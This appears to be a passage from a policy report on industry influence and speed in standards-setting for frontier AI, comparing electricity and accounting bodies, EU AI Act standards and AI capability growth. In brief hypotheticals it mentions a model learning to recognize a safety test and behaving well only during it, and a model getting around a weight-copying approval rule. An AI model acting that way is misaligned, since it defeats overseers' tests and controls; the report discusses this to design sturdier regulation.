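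Some of the changes were defensible. In December 2008 the SEC had recommended that FASB keep fair-value accounting but clarify how to apply it in inactive markets. But FASB probably would not have finished in three weeks without the threat, and its guaranteed income did not protect it from pressure from Congress.

### What limited industry's control

| | Electricity | Accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Fees that electricity users ultimately pay | Compulsory fee on public companies |
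| Who votes | Companies and others in ten segments, with two-thirds needed | Seven full-time board members, with four votes needed |
| Agency's power to amend | FERC can order changes but not write them | The SEC can overrule FASB or write its own rule |
| Deadlines | FERC can set them for NERC | The law asks for prompt action but sets no dates |
| Penalties | NERC or FERC can fine a company, originally up to $1 million a day per violation and now more with inflation | FASB has none, but the SEC can take companies to court |

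The strongest limit on industry in either system is FERC's power to order a standard by a date, combined with the NERC board's power to bypass the ballot. Neither power would have been enough alone. From 2007 to 2010, FERC could order standards, but companies could vote down the ones drafted in response. If the board had been able to bypass the ballot without an order from FERC, it would have had to start the conflict with industry itself. In 2023, the board gained a limited power to bypass the ballot without such an order.

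Penalties also matter, because companies broke NERC's pre-2005 rules, which covered some of the same problems. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, the utility responsible agreed to pay $25 million.

FASB's voting rule limits industry's influence earlier in the process. A ballot like NERC's would probably never have produced the 1993 proposal on stock options, because the companies that opposed it would have been voting. FASB's small board, whose members hold no outside jobs, could propose it. Industry then had to oppose the proposal publicly, and it won by going to Congress.

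Compulsory funding is worth having because it stops companies from punishing a standards body by withholding donations. Companies can still lobby the people who supervise the body, though, and these cases don't prove that compulsory funding changed a decision.

Other features mostly slowed the process. Repeated ballots with a two-thirds threshold can improve a text, and many utilities defend them for that reason, but they also give opponents several chances to stall. NERC recommended in November 2020 that the industry improve how it handles sudden losses of solar power, and a later review called for mandatory reporting of such events. The first draft of the reporting standard won 32 percent of the vote in 2023, and the standard did not reach the board for adoption until June 2026, even though reporting rules should be among the easier ones to agree on.

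NERC is now trying to speed up its standards process. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes plans for simpler ballots and a faster path for urgent standards. The plans may not fix the failure of 2013, because the new subcommittee overseeing the process would report to the same committee that once ranked extreme weather a low priority. That committee's members in 2026 include employees of several large utilities.

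In emergencies, NERC can also issue an alert, which is not a standard but is quicker. In April 2026 its board approved an alert about data centers that suddenly disconnect from the grid. NERC listed essential actions for grid companies and asked them to report what they had done. This alert came about seven months after a weaker one in September 2025, far less time than the reporting standard took.

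### Copying these features for fewer than ten firms

A ballot like NERC's would be risky with so few companies. If a frontier AI law set up five voting segments, and Larkfield, Tarn, Oxbow and three other developers were the only voters in the developers' segment, a formula like NERC's would give them 0.6 of a segment's weight. With the other four segments at full weight, the six companies would hold 13 percent of the total, well short of the third needed to block a standard. But they might also be the only voters in the segments for cloud providers and large buyers of chips. They would then hold 1.8 out of 3.8, or 47 percent, and could block any standard.

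Limiting each company and its affiliates to one segment, as NERC's reformers have considered, would prevent this. A board like FASB would be simpler and would need only a handful of members, but they would be hard to recruit because many of the best candidates work for the developers and own stock in them. The board would have to pay well and make its members sell that stock.

Compulsory fees would matter more in frontier AI than in accounting, where thousands of companies share the cost. If six developers each voluntarily gave $10 million a year to a standards body with a $60 million budget, any of them could threaten to withdraw a sixth of its funding. Larkfield could easily afford a compulsory fee of that size, which is half a percent of its revenue.

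A frontier AI law should also copy section 215's rule that the agency may not defer to the standards body on competition. AI developers compete directly for customers, so Larkfield might support a safety test mainly because Oxbow would fail it. The test could still be good, but somebody other than Oxbow's rivals would have to decide whether it was. This competition also makes developers less likely than utilities to share an interest in keeping one another safe, although a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation on all of them.

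Anyone proposing an AI equivalent of these bodies would have to decide what happens when the body misses a deadline. FERC can take action against NERC for disobeying an order, but it cannot write the missing standard itself. In an industry with fewer than ten firms, an agency with the same limits might have to send the question back to the same few experts. A law could instead let the agency write a temporary standard, as the SEC can in accounting. The companies would then have a reason to finish on time, unless they expected to get an easier standard by lobbying the agency.

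## Studies of who writes standards and whose interests prevail

Companies fought FASB over stock options in Congress, so they had clearly won when it retreated in 1995. But most standards committees meet in private and settle their disputes before voting, so researchers have to infer whose interests prevailed from surveys, attendance lists and occasional lawsuits.

### How capture works

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. If Larkfield persuades a committee to drop a useless test, it has influenced the standard but not captured it. A standard that is bad because nobody on the committee understood the subject isn't captured either.

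The usual explanation of capture starts with how unevenly costs and benefits fall. Suppose a proposed test would cost six developers $10 million each and give 300 million people extra safety worth $1 each. The test is worth five times what it costs. But each developer would come out ahead by spending anything up to $10 million to defeat it, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending a $1 benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this argument from economists of the 1970s, who held that the time and money needed to get informed and organized keep the public from matching an industry's pressure.

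Committees make the imbalance worse because members usually cover their own costs and projects run for years. If an engineer's time and travel cost $300,000 a year, a three-year project costs Larkfield $900,000, less than a tenth of what it would save by defeating the test. A consumer group would have to raise the same sum from people who each stand to gain $1.

Companies also control much of the technical information. Larkfield knows how its models behaved in unpublished tests and can choose which results to bring to a meeting. Outside experts are not fully independent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that the large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

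Excluding AI companies from a committee would not make it neutral, though. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, all of whom could try to sway a regulator. It also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out.

To establish capture, a researcher would have to show that a company was present on the committee, that it influenced the text, and that its influence harmed the public. For example, Larkfield might send engineers to the Standard 100 committee, the engineers might get a test removed, and the weaker standard might then let a dangerous model through. Most studies measure presence because it is easy to count. Influence is harder to measure because a company may support a change that would have happened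 anyway, and measuring harm requires knowing what a better standard would have achieved.

### What researchers have measured

For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of international product and accounting standards, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe. They asked managers when they learned about proposed standards and how much they could affect them. In product standards, European companies reported more success than American ones. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to each European country having one main national body that fed into the international ones, while many American standards bodies competed with one another. In accounting the pattern reversed, because the United States had a single strong representative in the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and Europe was fragmented. Money and expertise helped, but companies also had to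 hear about a proposal early and have access to the right committee.

These are managers' own estimates of their influence, and a manager who liked the final text may have overestimated the company's effect on it. The national pattern may also fit AI poorly, because a large American company can join several European national bodies through its subsidiaries.

Accounting researchers have come closest to tracing influence over a standard to the harm that results. FASB had proposed to abolish a method of accounting for mergers that many companies liked. In 2001, under pressure from Congress, it abolished the method but also ended the yearly write-offs of goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for another company beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Companies now had to record a loss only if they estimated that their goodwill had fallen in value, and outsiders could hardly check the estimate.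 Karthik Ramanna found in 2008 that companies that had defended the old method lobbied for this rule, and that companies supported it more strongly if it gave them more discretion.

In a 2012 follow-up, Ramanna and Ross Watts studied companies whose share prices suggested that their goodwill had lost value, and found that many recorded no loss. The pattern partly fit managers' private incentives and did not support FASB's expectation that managers would use their estimates to inform investors. This is unusually good evidence, but it is correlational, and we don't know how investors would have fared under the rule FASB might otherwise have written.

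An industry may influence standards even without lobbying, because FASB's members keep habits of thought from the jobs they gave up to join. Abigail Allen and Ramanna found in 2013 that members with backgrounds in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant but less reliable, partly because they favored fair-value methods.

Research on US federal agencies is more mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence through public comments, but later studies with more data found it. The paper also describes an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject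 them, probably to protect the rule in court. Counting citations would therefore overstate those groups' influence.

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 sessions in early 2024, before any US state had passed a frontier AI law. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think industry had captured US policy on these models, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mostly feared weak regulation or none, whereas the classic theory of capture predicts strict rules that keep out new competitors. They mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. These counts are probably too high, because the interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered.

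Researchers have since become more alarmed, but they have not measured much more. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call the situation an emergency but say they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists cover, and journalists rarely report quiet changes to clauses in committee drafts.

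### Two abuses that reached the Supreme Court

Two antitrust cases reveal more than surveys do about how a standards committee can go wrong, because courts can make companies hand over letters and answer questions under oath.

In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, had just won an important customer with a version that included a time delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who drafted the reply. ASME sent the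 reply on its letterhead. The reply implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that the device violated the code.

Hardin worked for Hartford, the insurer that had spent a century making boilers safer, so an employer's good safety record did not guarantee good conduct on a committee. McDonnell & Miller needed only an interpretation of the code, and the wording of the code did not change. A static reference would not have prevented this, because a committee can keep interpreting an edition after a law has fixed it.

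In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that ASME was liable under antitrust law. ASME had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it, but Hardin and James had acted with its apparent authority, and customers believed the letter because of ASME's name. The Court reasoned that liability would give ASME an incentive to police its volunteers.

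The second case involved an open vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote, including a sales director's wife and Allied employees who had nothing to do with electrical products. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390 and would have passed easily without the recruits.

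The association's board found that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. The meeting was open, anyone could join, and the members voted. These are real safeguards, but a company with $100,000 to spend on memberships and travel could overcome them.

Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 against Allied, the steel company. Allied had argued that the constitutional protection for lobbying the government, even for selfish reasons, also covered influencing a code that governments routinely adopt. The Court disagreed because a private association whose members have financial interests in the outcome is not a legislature. But the damages at issue covered only sales that Indian Head lost through the code's own effect on the market, apart from its adoption by governments. If Larkfield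 persuaded a regulator to adopt a bad version of Standard 100, it would usually still have the protection for lobbying.

Congress later reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which requires courts to weigh the benefits of a body's standards work against the harm to competition. A body that has notified the antitrust authorities of its work pays actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, it needs procedures much like those in OMB's circular. The Act does not protect the companies on a body's committees, so a company that repeated Allied's scheme would still risk triple damages.

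Antitrust law would catch only some abuses in frontier AI. Hydrolevel and Indian Head sued because they had lost sales. If Larkfield used a safety test to shut out Oxbow, Oxbow could sue too. If all the developers agreed on a lax limit, no competitor would have lost anything, and members of the public would find it hard to show an injury that antitrust law recognizes.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Nobody outside the European standards bodies has a full list of the people writing standards for the EU AI Act. The European Commission (2025) confirmed in written answers that JTC 21 keeps minutes and a list of participants but shares them only with its members. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that even this list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

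Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list of participants for its report *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they were taking part, or who others said were, and found 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
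| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group combines the first two rows and reports that corporate interests make up 55 percent. It identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. But the Commission put the number of experts at over 200 at about that time, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* puts it at more than 300 in May 2025, so the group may have found fewer than half of the experts. Consultants also have more to gain than civil servants from advertising on LinkedIn that they write AI standards, which is an obvious reason to suspect bias in who reports membership online, though the group sees no reason to suspect it.

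In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of JTC 21's experts. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025, but did not report how many people answered.

Both counts could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants as industry because their clients are unknown. If the 24 consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, industry's share of the 143 would fall from 55 percent to 38 percent. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends on who pays the consultants, which JTC 21 does not require them to disclose.

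Head counts also don't show who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Large companies can join the national body of every country where they have an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make similar points in a meeting, then realizing that "they all have the same line manager". National delegations hold the votes, and Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of them. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed on, which limits their power, but they can help shape that position.

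Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small companies each have an EU-recognized organization that can take part in standards work without a vote. The Commission gives these four organizations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not only AI. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets €366,000 of that. The one engineer in the Larkfield hypothetical would cost most of ETUC's share. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, described attending meetings and consolidating comments as a full-time job. An expert from another nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that many academics and civil society groups don't know they can participate.

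These groups do have influence, however. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC, Small Business Standards and the consumer organization ANEC all attended the November 2025 plenary, which had around 200 registered participants, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). A small company without such an organization would find it harder to influence the standards, because it can typically join only its own country's national body, while a multinational joins several.

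The best evidence about influence on the text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that OpenAI and xAI cite in their frameworks. According to an expert on both the international committee and JTC 21, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international version was also the editor for the European project. But the Commission judged the standard unsuitable, partly because ISO treats risk as risk to the organization, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 went through the text line by line and departed from it where the Act required.

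Although industry supplied people, the text and the editor, it lost on the main point because a public authority checked the result against its own reading of the law. The dispute still delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. Some people involved suspect that companies wanted the delay, but they offer no proof.

Efforts to speed up delayed standards may now narrow participation. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to give its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. This is a sensible way to finish drafts quickly, but it favors those who had the resources to participate earlier.

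Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September 2025 and closed it on November 25, 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews their standards meaningfully before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested how.

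The decision supports the Commission, but it does not establish who dominates JTC 21, because Anjinho was judging the Commission's conduct and her powers do not extend to private standards bodies.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU used a more open process to write its code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent chairs drafted the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions before drafting began.

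All participants could comment on drafts, but model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this process at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21's. But its account ends in January 2025, before the chairs published the third draft in March and the final code in July, about two months late.

Three changes between the drafts bear on industry's influence:

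- Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Under the final code, signatories must take fundamental rights into account when looking for risks, but discrimination is not among the four risks that they always have to assess.
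- The first draft would have made signatories publish how they respect copyright holders' refusals to let AI companies use their work. The final code only encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy.
- Google publicly criticized mandatory outside testing in early 2025. The final code kept it, with its exemption for similarly safe models.

The copyright change is the easiest to attribute to industry. Model providers wanted to disclose less, copyright holders wanted them to disclose more, and no other large group had a reason to ask for the weaker wording. The change on discrimination has a plausible legal explanation, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate. Companies also wanted a shorter list of risks, so both explanations may be right. Industry won at most an exemption on outside testing.

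Birhane and colleagues write that the code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. That is a fair description of the third draft, but the final code restored some of what that draft had removed. Without a full public record of the workshops, outsiders cannot match the providers' requests to the changes that followed.

Companies could also influence the code without leaving a record. Because the code is voluntary, the chairs had to write something that the largest developers would sign, so a developer could weaken a draft just by being likely to refuse it. By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the Act. The long list of signatories could mean that the code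 requires little, or that companies preferred a demanding code to arguing their case with the Commission alone. Meta's refusal suggests that the code imposed some burden, but Meta may have objected mainly to the copyright rules.

### What company experts know

Companies and the Commission reply that committees need company experts. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. Wei and colleagues worry about capture but also consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

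Some of this knowledge is hard to get elsewhere. A Larkfield engineer may know that a model passes one of the Standard 100 tests only because it has learned to recognize the test. An outsider with ordinary access might not discover this for months. If the committee excluded the engineer, it could adopt a test that doesn't work.

But companies do not always share what they know. Tran and colleagues analyzed 2,664 substantial comments that organizations and individuals sent to US agencies about possible AI rules. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These findings give less reason to fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least through public comments, but they also weaken companies' claim to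 be its main source.

The study can't settle the matter, because it counts citations. An engineer's comment describing an unpublished failure in a company's own tests may cite nothing and still be the most useful comment an agency receives. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, also cited more than the companies did. And agencies get information from private meetings and other sources that a study of written comments doesn't cover.

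Even if company experts know the most about a test, that doesn't qualify them to decide how many failures the public should accept. Larkfield's engineer can tell a committee that a limit of 5 dangerous answers in 1,000 would delay a release by three months, but Larkfield's view of whether the extra safety is worth the delay depends on what the delay would cost it. In offshore drilling, API's committees decided both the technical questions and how much risk to accept, and the Macondo blowout revealed gaps in their standards. The Commission's objection to conflict-of-interest rules is a good reason to let company engineers join the discussion, but a weaker reason to let them vote on the limit.

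## Measurements of how fast standards and AI systems change

The first European standard for the AI Act gained legal effect 41 months after the European Commission requested it. If a standard for frontier models took that long, developers could replace the systems it was written for several times before it took effect. Adding outside voters to a standards committee may make its standards fairer, but it doesn't speed up the process.

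### How long standards take

ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Its committees work on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months and review each standard at least every five years. The European Commission estimates that European standards take six years on average, and it hopes to cut that to four, though it and ISO may not measure from the same starting point. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, notes that although cement changes slowly, the revision of Europe's main cement standard has been under way for over a decade.

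Commercial conflict is one cause of delay. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examined the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the standards that computers use to exchange data. It covered drafts that working groups handled between 1993 and 2003, while the Internet was changing from an academic network into a commercial one. Standards took longer to agree on in groups where a larger share of the mailing list wrote from company addresses, which Simcoe used as a sign of commercial interest.

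Hard topics might attract companies and also take longer for other reasons, so Simcoe compared standards with the task force's informational documents, which carry no endorsement and give companies less to fight over. The informational documents did not slow down in the same way, which makes commercial conflict a more likely explanation. The effect could be larger for AI safety. Internet companies needed some agreement because their products had to connect, whereas a developer that dislikes a proposed safety limit may be happy with no limit.

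A standard keeps aging after a law cites it, but no known study measures the age of the editions that US federal rules cite. In one extreme case, OSHA's rule on overhead cranes still cited a 1967 design code in the 2020s. OSHA softens the effect by not fining employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. This is sensible, but employers can't tell from the rule alone what OSHA will accept.

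### The JTC 21 timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems, due by April 2025. |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act. |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline. |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline. |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work. |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules. |
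| July 2026 | The Omnibus becomes law. |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard for the AI Act gains legal effect. |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses such as hiring and lending. |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the extended deadline as August 2025. JTC 21's own slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give it as August 2026. Most of the standards were not finished by either date.

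The Commission made its request 14 months before the Act was published, so the experts started work without knowing the final text. They also spent a long time agreeing on what to write. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes disputes over the scope of new projects as "testing the limits of decision-making processes". According to JTC 21's slides, many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Smith points to a more basic problem: the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

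Besides handing six late drafts to a small group, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its formal vote if the public enquiry went well. They say comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. A consumer group could therefore find a real mistake, convince everyone of it, and still see companies gain a presumption of conformity from the uncorrected text. The standards bodies defend the measures as temporary and note that anyone can still comment. The Commission can also refuse to list a flawed standard, but after so many delays it would be under pressure to accept one.

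The measures were supposed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. By late October the bodies had published one, EN 18286, on quality management. It was the first to be published even though the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 had delayed it for more than a year. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

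The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. It cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first of these rules would have applied (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

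Legislators postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months partly because harmonised standards weren't ready, even though companies could comply with the Act without them. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, or on a final date if that came first. A slow standards committee could therefore have delayed the law until that final date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and the Parliament rejected this approach in favor of fixed dates.

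The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which began on time with the code of practice in place of a standard. The code's drafters finished in about ten months, partly because no national delegations had to vote. The code also has a weaker legal effect than a standard, so companies had less reason to fight over each clause.

If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in December 2026 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in May 2030.

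### How fast AI systems change

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of growth in AI capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes these tasks much faster than the expert.

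The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

These figures are least reliable for the best models. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. On the longest tasks, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

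METR released a new version of its time horizon measurement in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, and its full title adds that these capabilities are harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment. For instance, researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. So models can improve very quickly at writing software without improving as quickly at the work of a standards committee.

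Progress may also be speeding up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. A regulator would struggle to check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

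Individual tests can go out of date even faster. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments that it has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in another post. If a law had named this test without specifying a setup, OpenAI could have reported either score.

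### The lag in numbers

If a standard takes L months to write and a capability doubles every d months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. A 36-month writing period and a 7-month doubling time give just over five doublings, or about 35-fold growth. The newer doubling time of 129 days gives about eight and a half doublings, or about 360-fold growth, and METR's confidence interval for that doubling time gives a range of 120-fold to 1,500-fold.

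| Document | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ISO standard, fastest track | 18 | 6 | 19 |
| ISO standard, slowest track | 36 | 35 | 360 |
| EN 18286, from request to legal effect | 41 | 58 | 820 |
| Average European standard, Commission's goal | 48 | 120 | 2,600 |
| Average European standard now | 72 | 1,200 | 130,000 |

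In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Growth of 360-fold would bring that to 4,300 hours, roughly two years of full-time work. Growth of 130,000-fold would bring it to several centuries of full-time work, but that is not a credible forecast, because exponential trends end and small errors in the doubling time become enormous over six years. If the doubling time halved, the factor for a 36-month standard would also be about 130,000, instead of 360. People drafting a standard that takes three years can't know what models will be able to do when it comes out, though they would have a reasonable chance of guessing for a code that takes ten months.

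### Why growth doesn't make every safeguard obsolete

A 360-fold increase in the time horizon does not make every safeguard 360 times weaker. Suppose Larkfield requires two employees to approve any copying of its model's weights. If the model gets better at writing software, the rule still stops a dishonest employee from single-handedly copying the weights. The rule fails only if the model can get around the approval system, which might happen once its hacking ability reaches a certain level, or might never happen.

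Other safeguards weaken steadily as the horizon grows. Suppose Larkfield has an engineer check everything its model produces, and checking work is eight times faster than an expert doing it. A 12-hour task takes a manageable hour and a half to check. A 4,300-hour task takes about 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. Larkfield would have to check only a sample or use another model to check the work, and a standard requiring full human review would be unworkable.

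The time horizon is also a poor measure of some dangers. It mostly measures performance on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a model's horizon could double without the model becoming any more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. A model could also become more helpful to that person while its horizon stayed the same. A committee should therefore identify what a model must be unable to do for each safeguard to work, and then test whether models still can't do it.

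### What ages quickly and what doesn't

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for 36 months, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10^24, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's lower one of 10^25. Meanwhile, as developers' budgets grew, more models would exceed the thresholds, including some that were no longer especially dangerous for their time.

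Named tests age at least as fast. METR introduced its time horizon tasks in March 2025, expanded them in January 2026 and added much longer ones that November. It revised the tests twice in 20 months, which is about how long ISO's fastest track takes to produce one standard. Specific safeguards age at different rates. A list of phrases for a filter to block may work only until users find other wording, while a rule about who can enter a server room may last for decades.

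Duties to test a model before release, report serious incidents and make a named person responsible don't depend on how the model works, so they go out of date slowly. The JRC brief similarly expects standards for high-risk systems to set criteria for choosing accuracy measures and thresholds, because one set may not suit every system. It also suggests logging at least timestamps, software versions and user actions, which will probably still be worth recording in ten years.

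These duties last partly because they leave so much unspecified. A standard made up only of such duties would be slow to become outdated, but it would bring back the problem of companies setting their own limits.

Limits on harm may last longer than the tests that measure it. ASME kept its factor of safety at five for decades while boiler materials and inspection methods changed, then lowered it to four and later to 3.5. A law could likewise fix a limit of 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 requests and let an agency replace the requests as they became outdated. By choosing the requests, the agency would partly set the limit, because 5 failures on easy requests are very different from 5 on hard ones.

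### Four ways to keep the law current

Suppose a law makes the 2026 edition of Standard 100 binding in January 2027. That July, Larkfield's engineers discover that models have learned to recognize one of the standard's tests and behave well only during it. The committee needs 18 months to publish a corrected test, and a federal agency then usually needs two years to amend its rules.

| Method | When developers must run a better test | Who decides |
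|---|---|---|
| Static reference | January 2031 | The agency, after public comment |
| Static reference that expires after three years | January 2030, if the agency is ready | The agency, after public comment |
| Dynamic reference | January 2029 | The committee |
| Interim guidance with legal force | October 2027, if the agency needs three months | The agency, perhaps without public comment |

Under static reference, developers keep running a useless test for three and a half years, but a public official is accountable for every change. Dynamic reference, if courts allow it, shortens that period by two years, but voters couldn't remove anyone responsible if the committee dropped the test instead of fixing it.

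An expiry date helps only if it makes the agency work faster. In this example, the agency gets the repaired test in January 2029 and has one year to do what normally takes two. If it misses that deadline, the law either leaves developers with no test or extends the old one. The Omnibus is a discouraging precedent because EU legislators postponed a fixed date when the standards were unfinished. A law with an expiry date should state what applies if nobody acts, such as a temporary test chosen by the agency.

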